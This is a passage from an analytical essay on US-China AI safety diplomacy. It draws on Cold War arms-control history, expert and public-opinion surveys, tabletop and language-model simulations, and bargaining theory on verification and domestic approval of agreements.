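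Rough parity between the Soviet and American arsenals is another rival explanation. In 1967 the Soviet Union was still rapidly building offensive missiles, and a freeze would have left it behind. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists parity among the conditions that helped cooperation. It explains the timing of the final agreement better than the scientists' argument does, because that argument had hardly changed since 1964.

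Experts play a large part in both of the best-known scholarly accounts. *Unarmed Forces* (Evangelista, 1999) compares several arms issues under successive Soviet leaders. According to Physics Today's review, Evangelista argues that cross-border networks of activists and scientists influenced both the Soviet and US governments. In a later talk, he stressed that respected scientists had privileged access to leaders in the Soviet Union, while in the United States they had to compete with other groups.

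Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (online 2009) traces the theory of arms control to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared beliefs about causes and remedies. In Adler's account, the US government then adopted the theory as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. The treaty's content supports an American origin, because it fitted well with the ideas of Thomas Schelling, a leading American theorist of arms control, as the historian James Cameron notes. Schelling, Kissinger and Doty had all attended the same Harvard-MIT seminar around 1960.

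Timerbaev's file isn't enough to show whether Evangelista or Adler is right, because American ideas reached it through officials and scholars at the same time. It does support their shared claim that expert arguments helped put ABM limits on the Soviet agenda by 1966. The evidence that these arguments also led the Soviet Union to sign the ABM Treaty in 1972 is much weaker.

### American instruments at a Soviet test site

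The second case tests whether removing a government's stated objection changes its position. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, which they left out partly because they couldn't agree on how to detect them. In August 1985, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined and suggested that the Soviets might still be conducting small tests.

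Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had the idea of sending civilian scientists to monitor both countries' test sites, and pitched it to a Soviet delegation at a conference in Virginia. In October 1985, Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist with access to Gorbachev, described a similar idea to the American physicist Frank von Hippel on a bus in Copenhagen. Nearly forty years later, in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), von Hippel still didn't know whether Velikhov had thought of it himself or heard it from a colleague, so historians will also struggle to trace where it came from.

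On 28 May 1986, the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three stations around the main test site in each country, according to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). Velikhov told the Americans to come right back while the opportunity lasted. They took 20 tons of equipment to Kazakhstan, and the first station was in place by mid-July.

The stations recorded ground movement. An underground explosion sends out waves much as an earthquake does, and seismologists estimate the explosion's power from the size of those waves. The local rock can strengthen or weaken the waves, so instruments near the site help correct estimates made from far away. Nearby instruments can also detect smaller blasts.

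With Soviet tests halted, the team at first had no nuclear explosions to record. In 1987, the Soviets set off 20 tons of chemical explosive to demonstrate the sensitivity of instruments about 100 kilometres away. Both countries then observed a limit of 150 kilotons for underground nuclear tests, 7,500 times the size of this explosion. But a country that wanted to cheat might muffle a small nuclear explosion, a possibility that had first drawn Cochran to the subject. The demonstration didn't settle how well the stations would detect a muffled explosion.

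The project was more striking as evidence that the Soviets would accept monitoring. A government secretly continuing its tests would have been foolish to let foreigners install sensors beside the site. Moscow also wanted the publicity. The party leadership told its propaganda department to promote the project, and one of the American seismologists strongly suspected that the Soviets had more than scientific motives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*. Those motives hardly weaken the evidence, since the sensors worked the same regardless. A more important limitation is that this was a private project with a few stations, and Moscow could end it whenever it liked.

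The measurements had a major effect in Congress, according to von Hippel, and Cochran recalled that a briefing won over several moderate Democrats. The administration still refused a ban. It said publicly that the United States had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence, and better sensors couldn't meet that objection. Some proposals for Reagan's missile defence programme also used lasers powered by nuclear explosions, so their supporters had another reason to want testing to continue.

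Van der Vink and Paine, who studied the verification talks of 1982 to 1990, argue that opponents of a ban exaggerated the uncertainties of seismic monitoring to keep testing going. Paine wasn't neutral, since he had organised Cochran's briefing for the Democrats, but the administration's behaviour fits their account. It still refused a ban after the experiment had weakened the case that nobody could verify one.

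### Access, timing and missing records

In Moscow, ideas from unofficial contacts gained influence when someone inside the government wanted them. Novikov was looking for arguments against ABM systems before Timerbaev's file was complete, and Velikhov served a leader who had already stopped nuclear testing. The NRDC's allies in Washington were in Congress, which could put pressure on the president but couldn't negotiate a test ban. The Clinton administration later negotiated a comprehensive ban.

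In 1989, during another joint experiment, a Soviet negotiator told Cochran's group that Moscow would remove nuclear warheads from its surface ships, without verification, if Washington did the same. Cochran took the offer to General Colin Powell, who rejected it. Two years later, with the Soviet Union collapsing, both governments removed the warheads anyway. Researchers assessing the message in 1990 would have counted it as a failure, but by 1992 they might have given Cochran too much credit for the change.

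These cases can't show how often unofficial dialogues work, because historians mostly know about such dialogues through the treaties that followed. There may be no written record of some conversations that changed a minister's mind, or of many more that had no effect. Evangelista said that there was less in the Soviet archives than one might hope (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy, 1994).

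Even the participants disagreed about whether Pugwash had influenced governments. At the Moscow meeting in 1967, the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov complained that no Pugwash proposal had ever come into effect. Five years later, Millionshchikov drafted a report for the Soviet Academy crediting Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty and the partial test ban of 1963, which was already in force when Vinogradov made his complaint.

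## Expert surveys, public opinion experiments and simulated negotiations

Historians waited decades for the Soviet evidence, but a diplomat planning next spring's talks with Beijing needs an answer sooner. Researchers can poll people who have negotiated with China, or the citizens whose support a government may need. They can also have people play governments in a simulated negotiation.

### Thirteen experts and twelve topics

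Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people who work on unofficial dialogues or AI safety. Each scored twelve possible topics for a government dialogue on AI safety from 1 to 5 for both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress, given the many ways such talks fail, and value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Some topics came from Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of American and Chinese documents, and others from news coverage of the dialogue the two governments announced in May.

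Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, although the unofficial group saw the topics as more urgent. They disagreed about feasibility. The former officials put only two topics above 50%: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics ranked highest: the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and renewed talks on nuclear risk. Only the nuclear talks had passed 50% with the former officials, so a government that followed the combined ranking would spend most of its time on topics they rated at 50% or lower. Kimmel still favours the other three, because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments'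 interests generally align.

It's hard to say which group judged feasibility better. The former officials know how talks with China fail, but past failures may have made them too pessimistic. They may have rated nuclear risk highly only because Biden and Xi had already agreed on a sentence about it. Someone could score both groups in two years by checking which of the twelve topics have progressed.

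Thirteen people is also a very small sample. If one of the seven former officials had answered 5 instead of 1 on a topic, the group's average would have moved by more than half a point. Kimmel found the respondents through professional contacts and, in the unofficial group, referrals, so many of them may share friends and assumptions. Nobody answered for the Chinese government. The poll is decent evidence that some experienced American negotiators expect little from most of these topics, and it gives officials a short list to try first. But because the respondents rated topics and not terms, a high score for nuclear risk doesn't show which sentence about nuclear weapons either government would sign.

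### What the public prefers in seven countries

The largest recent experiment on public attitudes is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between two invented proposals whose features varied at random, which let researchers estimate how much each feature changed people's choices. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. Respondents made these choices for AI at work, in policing and in war.

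Across all seven countries, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that favoured safety than one that favoured innovation. Their preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large, and was stronger for military AI than for the other two uses.

That small average hides differences between countries, including the two that matter most here. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules. The Chinese government, however, says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, so predicting its position from these results would have given the wrong answer. Washington's stated position is less international than American public opinion.

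Chinese survey answers also need careful interpretation. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the country's quiet public debate about AI to control rather than consent. People who rarely hear criticism of their government's AI policy may not have much of an opinion on the alternatives. *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security*, a survey by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, is perhaps more useful to a negotiator. Its respondents believed that the United States was trying to contain China's development, but still supported economic cooperation. An American proposal that looks like containment may therefore be hard to defend in China, even if its contents are harmless.

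Other surveys suggest that Americans view international bodies fairly favourably when they don't have to choose between those and national ones. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans rated US dominance in AI as very important but still preferred multinational and public-private forms of governance. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, international scientific organisations were among Americans' top choices to decide how such systems develop.

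Public support has limits, though. In June 2026, 55% of 1,007 likely voters supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). That was the least popular of the fifteen measures on which the institute compared Democrats and Republicans, and it didn't cover coordination with China, which isn't an ally.

The people who decide may also differ from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg's "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did, but did not differ significantly on national versus international rules. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who rate themselves as more familiar with AI applications care more about American leadership.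 Officials who work on AI every day probably resemble these two groups more than the average voter, but well-paid professionals are still an imperfect proxy for senior national security officials.

### Whether support depends on China

Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary whether a rival would join or whether anyone would check compliance, the two conditions a negotiator would most like to know about. American polls that mention a rival offer some hints. The table below compares Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a Politico poll summarised in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), and a poll by Public First, a research company.

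| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place? | 67% in favour, 16% opposed |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if America might lose its lead? | Majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026, in Goddard | Acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind? | Split |
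| Public First, undated | Stay at the frontier, or develop AI responsibly even if countries like China take the lead? | 43% frontier, 35% responsible development |

Support for restraint looks weakest in polls where the question describes China actually taking the lead. But the polls also differed in their samples, their timing and the kind of restraint they asked about, so the mention of China may not explain the lower support.

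Wording can move answers this much. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. 63% chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

A bigger problem with using these polls to predict support for an agreement is that in all four questions, America either holds back alone or holds back without any mention of what others do. An agreement that China also joined would remove much of the disadvantage of holding back. Someone who chose the frontier in the Public First poll could support a pause that bound both countries without contradicting themselves.

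There is even less evidence on how the ability to check compliance affects public support. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a bipartisan majority of Americans favoured an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show whether their support depended on a way to check compliance. In an older poll by the America's New Majority Project, which has a partisan sponsor, 74% of Americans did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with agreements limiting AI. Inspections might reassure some of them, but others may expect Beijing to fool the inspectors.

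A fairly cheap experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would randomly show each respondent one of three versions of the same pause: only the United States pauses, China signs too, or China signs and inspectors check both countries' data centres. If support came out at 40%, 50% and 70%, China's signature would have added 10 points and the inspectors another 20. With 1,000 people per version, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points. Researchers could run the same experiment in China with the countries reversed, although Wang's caution would still apply.

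### What polls can reveal about limits at home

Polls are more useful for identifying clauses that would meet opposition at home, which helps estimate a government's win-set, the range of agreements it could get approved domestically. In May 2026, 10% of 1,068 American citizens thought US companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, and 53% thought they should not, according to YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026). For medical research, 39% were in favour of sharing. The former officials in Kimmel's poll thought fixing open-source software was one of the two most feasible topics. But it would require close cooperation, and a president might have to explain why American companies were helping Chinese ones.

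A pledge on human control would be much easier to defend. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans say it is extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China. So public opinion is probably not stopping Washington from putting the Shenzhen sentence about humans and military operations in writing.

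Still, Ortutay and Sanders also report that 67% of Americans disapprove of Trump's performance on AI. If his administration can tolerate that disapproval, it can probably refuse a popular treaty too. Public support for a clause often isn't enough to make a government sign, even though an unpopular clause can stop it from signing.

### How a simulated negotiation works

In a simulated negotiation, often called a tabletop exercise, people play governments and make decisions in a scenario that the organisers control. Suppose an organiser wants to know why Arvia and Belmar, the invented countries from earlier, can't agree on reporting AI incidents. She would go through roughly these steps:

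1. She assigns roles. Each team needs several ministers as well as a head of government, so that they can disagree.
2. She gives every player the same public background, and each team a private brief. Belmar's brief warns that naming an AI model would reveal what its laboratories can build. Arvia's brief says that its parliament wants quick reports.
3. The teams negotiate in rounds. After each round they submit a move, such as a draft clause, a private message or a refusal, and the organiser announces the consequences.
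4. Partway through, she introduces an event. One of Arvia's AI systems shuts down a hospital in Belmar, and Belmar's team has to decide whether it still opposes naming models.
5. In the debriefing, players step out of their roles and explain what they wanted, what they misunderstood and which offer they nearly accepted.

The debriefing is often the most informative part. If Arvia's team spent two rounds lengthening the deadline while Belmar cared only about the model's name, both teams will find out, and Arvia's real diplomats can avoid the same mistake.

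The numbers from such a game are much less useful. If the organiser wrote in Belmar's brief that it must have at least 24 hours to report, and the teams agree on 30, she has learned how well these players bargain over a limit she invented. Leaving the limit out doesn't help, because the players then have to guess it, and a serving official who knew the real limit would have the usual reasons to hide it.

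### Exercises about AI

Some recent exercises have involved the right participants, senior officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played members of a Cabinet facing a crisis caused by AI. The organisers wanted to help officials prepare for such risks, not to negotiate an agreement. Officials from one country could use the same format to argue over whether to sign a pledge, which would show which ministry objects and why.

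American and Chinese participants used role-play at unofficial talks in Thailand in May 2024. In one scenario, a weapon hits another country's plane and kills the pilot. The attacking country says it never intended this and the algorithm made a mistake. The organisers gave the countries names like Green-Land and Blue-Land, so nobody had to defend Washington or Beijing. An official told DefenseScoop that the scenarios and case studies were meant to show that broad principles alone would not help the two militaries in real situations.

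That is a useful lesson for the Shenzhen understanding. A rule that a human must approve the start of a major operation doesn't address a single drone firing by mistake or help the other side decide whether to believe the apology. But the organisers set out to make this point, so the exercise is poor evidence that the participants would have reached it by themselves.

Simulations can also surprise their designers. In one that Georgia Tech describes, participants played governments, organisations and AI companies. After a simulated World Health Organization report that pathogens made with AI were spreading across Central Asia, the player representing China quickly closed the borders and brought back pandemic-era lockdowns, causing confusion abroad and economic instability. Parv Mahajan, who directed the simulation, said there was "no way I could have predicted that response". Beijing might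 not respond this way, but someone drafting an agreement on AI emergencies would now think to ask whether a country has to warn its neighbours before it closes its borders, a question that might otherwise have come up only in a real emergency.

Researchers can test whether role-play predicts real decisions by restaging old negotiations. They could give players a disguised version of the Soviet brief from June 1967 and see whether the players insist, as the Soviets did, on discussing offensive weapons along with missile defences. A comparison group would read the same brief and guess what the government would do. The test would need many cases, including some in which the government never signed. The briefs would have to contain only what people knew at the time, because an author who knows that the Soviets signed in 1972 may slant them without meaning to.

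### Language models in the role of governments

Human players are expensive, so researchers have also tried language models. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares models with human experts in a wargame about a US-China conflict, with two moves and 21 possible actions. The models and the humans agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

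How aggressive the model was and how many actions it took also depended on whether the researchers told it to write out a discussion among the players or to state the team's actions directly. In the written discussions, the imaginary players barely interacted. That is a serious weakness in a simulated negotiation, where an organiser hopes to learn mostly from how one side responds to the other.

The models of early 2024 were far weaker than today's, so current ones may well match the experts more closely. But they still wouldn't be a guide to a government's private limits. Their training data about the Chinese government comes largely from what it and its observers have published, so they will tend to reproduce China's public position.

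Models are better suited to finding objections. An organiser can run the same negotiation several hundred times, change one clause in each batch, and collect every reason the simulated Chinese delegation gives for refusing. Most will be familiar or silly, but a retired Chinese diplomat could go through the rest in an afternoon and pick out the ones a real ministry might raise.

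## Bargaining theory: when a state gains by accepting a restraint

A simulated delegation can produce many objections to a clause, but someone still has to judge which of them would stop a real government from signing. Bargaining theory can help because it gives us a way to work out when a government that cares only about its own interests would gain by accepting a restraint, and therefore which changes should lead a government that has refused to sign after all.

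### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Arvia and Belmar, the invented countries from earlier, are each deciding whether to hold back from building a dangerous kind of AI model. Each government gets a payoff, a number that stands for how good it thinks the outcome is:

- T = 5 if it builds the model while the other holds back
- R = 3 if both hold back
- P = 1 if neither does
- S = 0 if it holds back alone

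If the two states choose only once, they are in the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister saw at A Coruña. Each state builds whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other builds. Both therefore end up with 1, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back.

Repetition can change the result, because Arvia can respond once it discovers that Belmar has cheated. Suppose that Belmar can cheat unnoticed for k periods, after which both countries build forever. A payoff next period is worth d times the same payoff now, so with a discount factor (d) of 0.9, it is worth 90% as much next period and 81% as much the period after. The discount reflects both impatience and the risk that the agreement will end for an unrelated reason, such as an election.

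If Belmar always holds back, it gets R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). If it cheats, it gets T for k periods and then P for ever:

T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + d^k × P/(1 − d)

Holding back is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + d^k × P, which rearranges to:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, restraint holds if cheating would go unnoticed for six periods, but not for seven.

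Suppose that a lead in AI is worth more, so that T is 9. The right-hand side rises to 6/8, or 0.75. Since 0.9² is 0.81 and 0.9³ is 0.73, restraint holds only if a breach goes unnoticed for no more than two periods. The table shows two more variations.

| Case | T | R | P | d | Unnoticed periods allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Lead worth more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
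| Racing more costly | 5 | 3 | −1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Future worth less | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 |

Verification can therefore take some time, but the acceptable delay shrinks as the prize grows. If a period is three months, Arvia could tolerate a delay of eighteen months when T is 5 but only six months when T is 9. A system that was good enough at the lower value can become useless at the higher one, even if the inspectors are as competent as before.

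### What the formula leaves out

Meeting the formula's condition makes lasting restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Both countries building forever is also stable, because neither gains by stopping alone. The model also leaves out false alarms. In practice, a misread electricity bill could end an agreement that both countries were keeping. S doesn't appear in the formula because it is the victim's payoff, but a government that might be the victim will still care about it a great deal when deciding whether to sign.

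The assumption that a cheater goes back to P once caught is a more serious problem for AI. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that if monitors detect a prohibited training run only after the model has been trained and copied, the detection comes too late to serve as a warning. If the cheater then keeps part of its lead and gets 2 per period instead of 1, the allowable delay with T at 9 falls from two periods to one. If it keeps enough of its lead to get 3, restraint can't survive even one unnoticed period, so monitors would have to catch the run while it was still going on.

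The formula also assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to a race. A government that expects to win may prefer to race, and then better monitoring won't help. As Daley puts it, verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". He therefore thinks an agreement between Washington and Beijing to warn each other about large training runs is most plausible while neither can be sure that a temporary lead would last. The incident channel of September 2026 is a modest agreement of roughly that kind.

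### Why a lasting agreement can be harder to reach

The analysis so far assumes only one possible agreement, but real governments can choose among many and disagree about which is best. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, therefore divides cooperation into two stages, in which states first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then enforce it. He models the enforcement stage as a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a delay in detection, and his condition for enforcement is the formula above in continuous time.

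Suppose one draft agreement gives Arvia 3.5 per period and Belmar 2.5, and another reverses this. Both countries do much better under either draft than without an agreement, when each gets 1. But the country getting 2.5 has more reason to cheat, so either draft holds only if cheating can go unnoticed for at most four periods, compared with six for an equal split.

Belmar can accept the worse draft today, or wait one period and hope that Arvia gives in. Belmar loses 1.5 by waiting, the difference between 2.5 and 1. If Arvia does give in, Belmar gains an extra 1 in every later period. With d at 0.9, Belmar gains on average by waiting if the chance that Arvia gives in by the next period is above 17%. With d at 0.95, which means both states care more about the future, an 8% chance is enough. But if the agreement would lapse three periods from now anyway, the chance has to be 88% (with d at 0.9),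 and Belmar would probably do better to sign.

A long future thus makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach. Fearon thinks this helps explain the early Cold War. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and that Washington shouldn't give up this bargaining power for little in return. He knew the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviets to tire of it first.

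A government holding out for better terms may give verification as its reason, which makes its refusal harder to explain. Fearon notes that when American military officers raised monitoring problems during the talks that led to the 1972 arms agreements, they often simply disliked the terms. How long a government holds out is somewhat better evidence than what it says, because waiting does less harm to a government that is comfortable without an agreement than to one that needs it badly and is pretending otherwise.

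If governments expect that nobody could enforce an agreement, they have little reason to bargain hard. In that case, Fearon expects them to discuss how to make enforcement possible, sign vague agreements for political purposes, or not bargain. The New Delhi declaration looks like a vague agreement signed for political purposes, though it would look the same if the signatories didn't think AI needed stronger rules.

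Fearon's result has two limitations. His model allows only two possible agreements, and he concedes that the theory makes no clear prediction about delay when states can split the difference. The model also has only two players. In a larger group, a government that holds out risks seeing the others go ahead without it, which makes waiting less attractive. That threat should work quite well on a middle-sized country but less well on the United States or China, because an agreement on advanced AI without either of them would be worth much less to everyone else.

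### Inspections that reveal too much

Letting inspectors in is the obvious way to detect cheating faster, but inspectors also see other things. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control.

To restate the formula in terms of chance, suppose monitors have a probability q of catching a cheater in each period. A state gains T − R by cheating for one period. If caught, it loses R − P in every later period, a loss worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Restraint therefore holds when q times that loss is at least T − R. In the starting example, q must be at least 11%, or at least 33% if T is 9.

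Suppose satellite images and electricity data give Arvia a 20% chance of catching Belmar if it cheats. That is enough when T is 5, so the two countries can make an agreement without inspectors. When T is 9, Arvia needs a 33% chance. But Belmar calculates that any inspection good enough to give Arvia more than a 30% chance would also reveal where Belmar's military AI runs and how to disable it. No level of inspection is acceptable to both, so there is no agreement, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

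Coe and Vaynman call these the transparency requirement and the security requirement. The security requirement exists because Arvia can't credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors see. They show that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But this result depends on the monitoring side being able to offer concessions on something else in return for restraint, and it is hard to think of a concession that would make up for a decisive lead in AI.

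Their account of Iraq shows why a refusal should not be taken as proof of guilt. Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, because inspections that could confirm the weapons were gone would also have revealed how Saddam Hussein was guarded. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

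The trade-off is milder when the restricted item is large, slow to build, easy to tell apart from civilian equipment and kept away from other secrets. AI meets only some of these conditions. A computing cluster for training a frontier model is hard to hide because it needs thousands of advanced chips and a lot of power and cooling. But the same cluster may also run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study this kind of problem in *Dual Use Deception*, which covers technologies with both civilian and military uses. Daley places AI computing between two of their examples: missiles in fixed silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

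Daley considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set threshold of computing power. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. From this they could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

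AI makes this worse, because better analysis tools extract more from the same data. A government has to worry about what a rival could infer from today's records with the AI systems available in five years. If it hands over less in response, the rival becomes less certain that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the rival country can demand more intrusive checks. Daley thinks better monitoring technology can therefore make agreement less likely.

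The remedy is a check that shows whether a state is complying and reveals as little else as possible. Suppose engineers develop a device that reports only whether a data centre has exceeded the agreed amount of computing. Belmar might then accept monitoring that gives Arvia a 40% chance of catching it cheating, and any chance from 33% to 40% would suit both states. Daley says it is still conjecture whether anyone can build a device that withstands a hostile state. Even a perfect device might measure the wrong thing, because some new capabilities come from giving a finished model more computing power when it answers, without a new training run.

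### Agreements that can pass at home

So far, this section has treated Arvia and Belmar as if each were one person. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a leader as negotiating at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with domestic legislators, ministries and interest groups. An agreement has to fall within both governments' win-sets, meaning the agreements each could get approved at home. Approval may require a formal vote, or only that the army doesn't object.

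Suppose the two countries are negotiating over how many times a year inspectors may visit each other's data centres. Arvia's parliament will approve any agreement with at least four visits, and Belmar's cabinet will approve any with at most ten. The win-sets overlap from four to ten, so the negotiators could settle on any number in that range.

Then Belmar's army gains a veto and announces that it will accept no more than six. The overlap shrinks to between four and six, which helps Belmar's negotiator because he can say that he would gladly agree to eight but the generals would not allow it. If the army's limit is three, however, the win-sets no longer overlap, and there is no agreement even if both leaders want one.

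A government that refuses to sign may therefore have a leader who wants the agreement but a legislature that would reject it. The United States is the standard example, since 34 of its 100 senators can block a treaty. But a leader who doesn't want an agreement can also blame the legislature, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which is happening.

Division at home sometimes helps. Putnam gives an example with two possible agreements, A and B:

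- 45% of the voters prefer A to no agreement, and no agreement to B.
- 45% prefer B to no agreement, and no agreement to A.
- 10% like B best, but would take A over no agreement.

Under majority rule, A and B would each pass with 55% of the vote. If 90% held the first view, only A would pass, and a foreign government would have fewer agreements to choose from. But this depends on the voting rule. If approval needed two thirds, the divided country could pass neither agreement, while the more united one could still pass A unanimously.

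Foreign pressure can also help a minority within a government get the policy it wants. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to free its domestic oil prices. Each government already had a faction that wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but couldn't get it adopted without outside pressure. American negotiators invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports. A sponsor of an AI pledge could look for a similar ally, perhaps a science ministry that already wants the tests the pledge would require.

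*The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archival research to challenge how well Putnam's theory describes real diplomacy. The basic version of the theory is too simple in one respect, because it assumes that the negotiator has no policy preferences and only wants a deal that will pass. Putnam later drops this assumption.

### Whether anyone can recognise a ripe moment

Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, argues that the terms of an agreement matter little until the time is right, whereas the other theories are mostly about what an agreement contains and who has to approve it. A conflict is ripe for negotiation when both sides believe they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate", which is painful for both and which neither can escape by escalating. Both must also see a way out, meaning they think a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one.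 They may then take up proposals that have been around for years.

In the formula, a hurting stalemate lowers P. When P fell from 1 to −1 in the table, restraint could survive ten unnoticed periods instead of six. Zartman, though, holds that the parties' beliefs matter rather than an outsider's measurements, and that the pain can still lie ahead. He cites South Africa, where the two sides opened negotiations in the early 1990s because they saw a catastrophe coming. If that can happen with AI, Washington and Beijing might agree to limits before a disaster, but they would need to believe that one was likely and that neither could avoid it by getting ahead.

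Critics have called the theory circular, because an analyst can label any moment ripe once negotiations have begun. Zartman replies that ripeness has its own signs, such as leaders saying they can't win or can't go on, and that researchers can look for these whether or not talks follow. He also says that ripeness is necessary but not sufficient for negotiation, so a ripe moment may pass without any.

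That answers the charge of circularity, but the theory is still of little use for planning. Zartman accepts that it can't predict when a ripe moment will come. O'Kane (2006), in *When Can Conflicts Be Resolved?*, goes further and argues from the Northern Ireland peace process that it doesn't help to predict when a conflict is ripe. Experienced diplomats also disagree about whether a particular moment is ripe. When US Secretary of State James Baker visited Belgrade in June 1991, he concluded that the Yugoslav parties didn't yet feel enough danger for serious talks. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the peace in Bosnia, called this "a crucial misreading".

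Pain can also make a government more stubborn. Zartman describes how American pressure during the hostage crisis of 1979–81 gave Iran another reason to resist, because giving in would have betrayed the cause. A Chinese government that sees chip controls as containment might react the same way.

In *Whither Ripeness Theory?*, Pruitt (2005) suggests treating readiness to negotiate as a matter of degree and studying each side separately. This is more practical for AI. Every few months, a researcher could record what each government says about whether it is winning the race, what the race's downsides are, and whether the other side would keep a deal. If those statements changed before an offer arrived, that would be real evidence for the theory.

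### Six conditions to test

The theories predict that the following changes should make a refusing state more likely to sign. Each prediction can also fail.

1. Faster detection. If a state refuses because it fears cheating, quicker detection should win it over even when the rest of the text stays the same. Better detection did not win over the Reagan administration on a nuclear test ban.
2. Less revealing inspection. A state that wants to protect its secrets should accept a method that catches the same cheating and exposes less. If it rejects every such method, it probably dislikes the limit itself.
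3. A rival's membership. A state in a prisoner's dilemma should refuse to hold back alone but be willing to sign together with its rival. If it stays out even after the rival has accepted the same limits, something else is stopping it.
4. A smaller expected lead. The government that is ahead should become more willing as the gap closes, or as it comes to doubt that its lead would last. The one behind should be keener at first, and should lose interest if it expects to overtake.
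5. A domestic majority. An election, a different approval procedure or a concession to a hostile ministry should allow a government to sign terms that it had turned down before. If the leader gets the votes and still refuses, opposition at home was an excuse.
6. A costly stalemate. A state should become more willing once both sides believe that racing hurts them and that neither can win. If only one side believes this, the other should hold out for better terms.

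## Four arms-control refusals that were reversed

Governments have sometimes joined arms-control agreements after refusing them for years, and we can test the six predictions against these reversals. Besides the Soviet change of mind on missile defences between 1967 and 1972, there are four other well-known cases. The Soviet Union accepted both a ban on intermediate-range missiles and surprise inspections for chemical weapons. China joined one nuclear treaty and signed another after condemning such treaties for years. The United States ratified a ban on chemical warfare fifty years after signing it.

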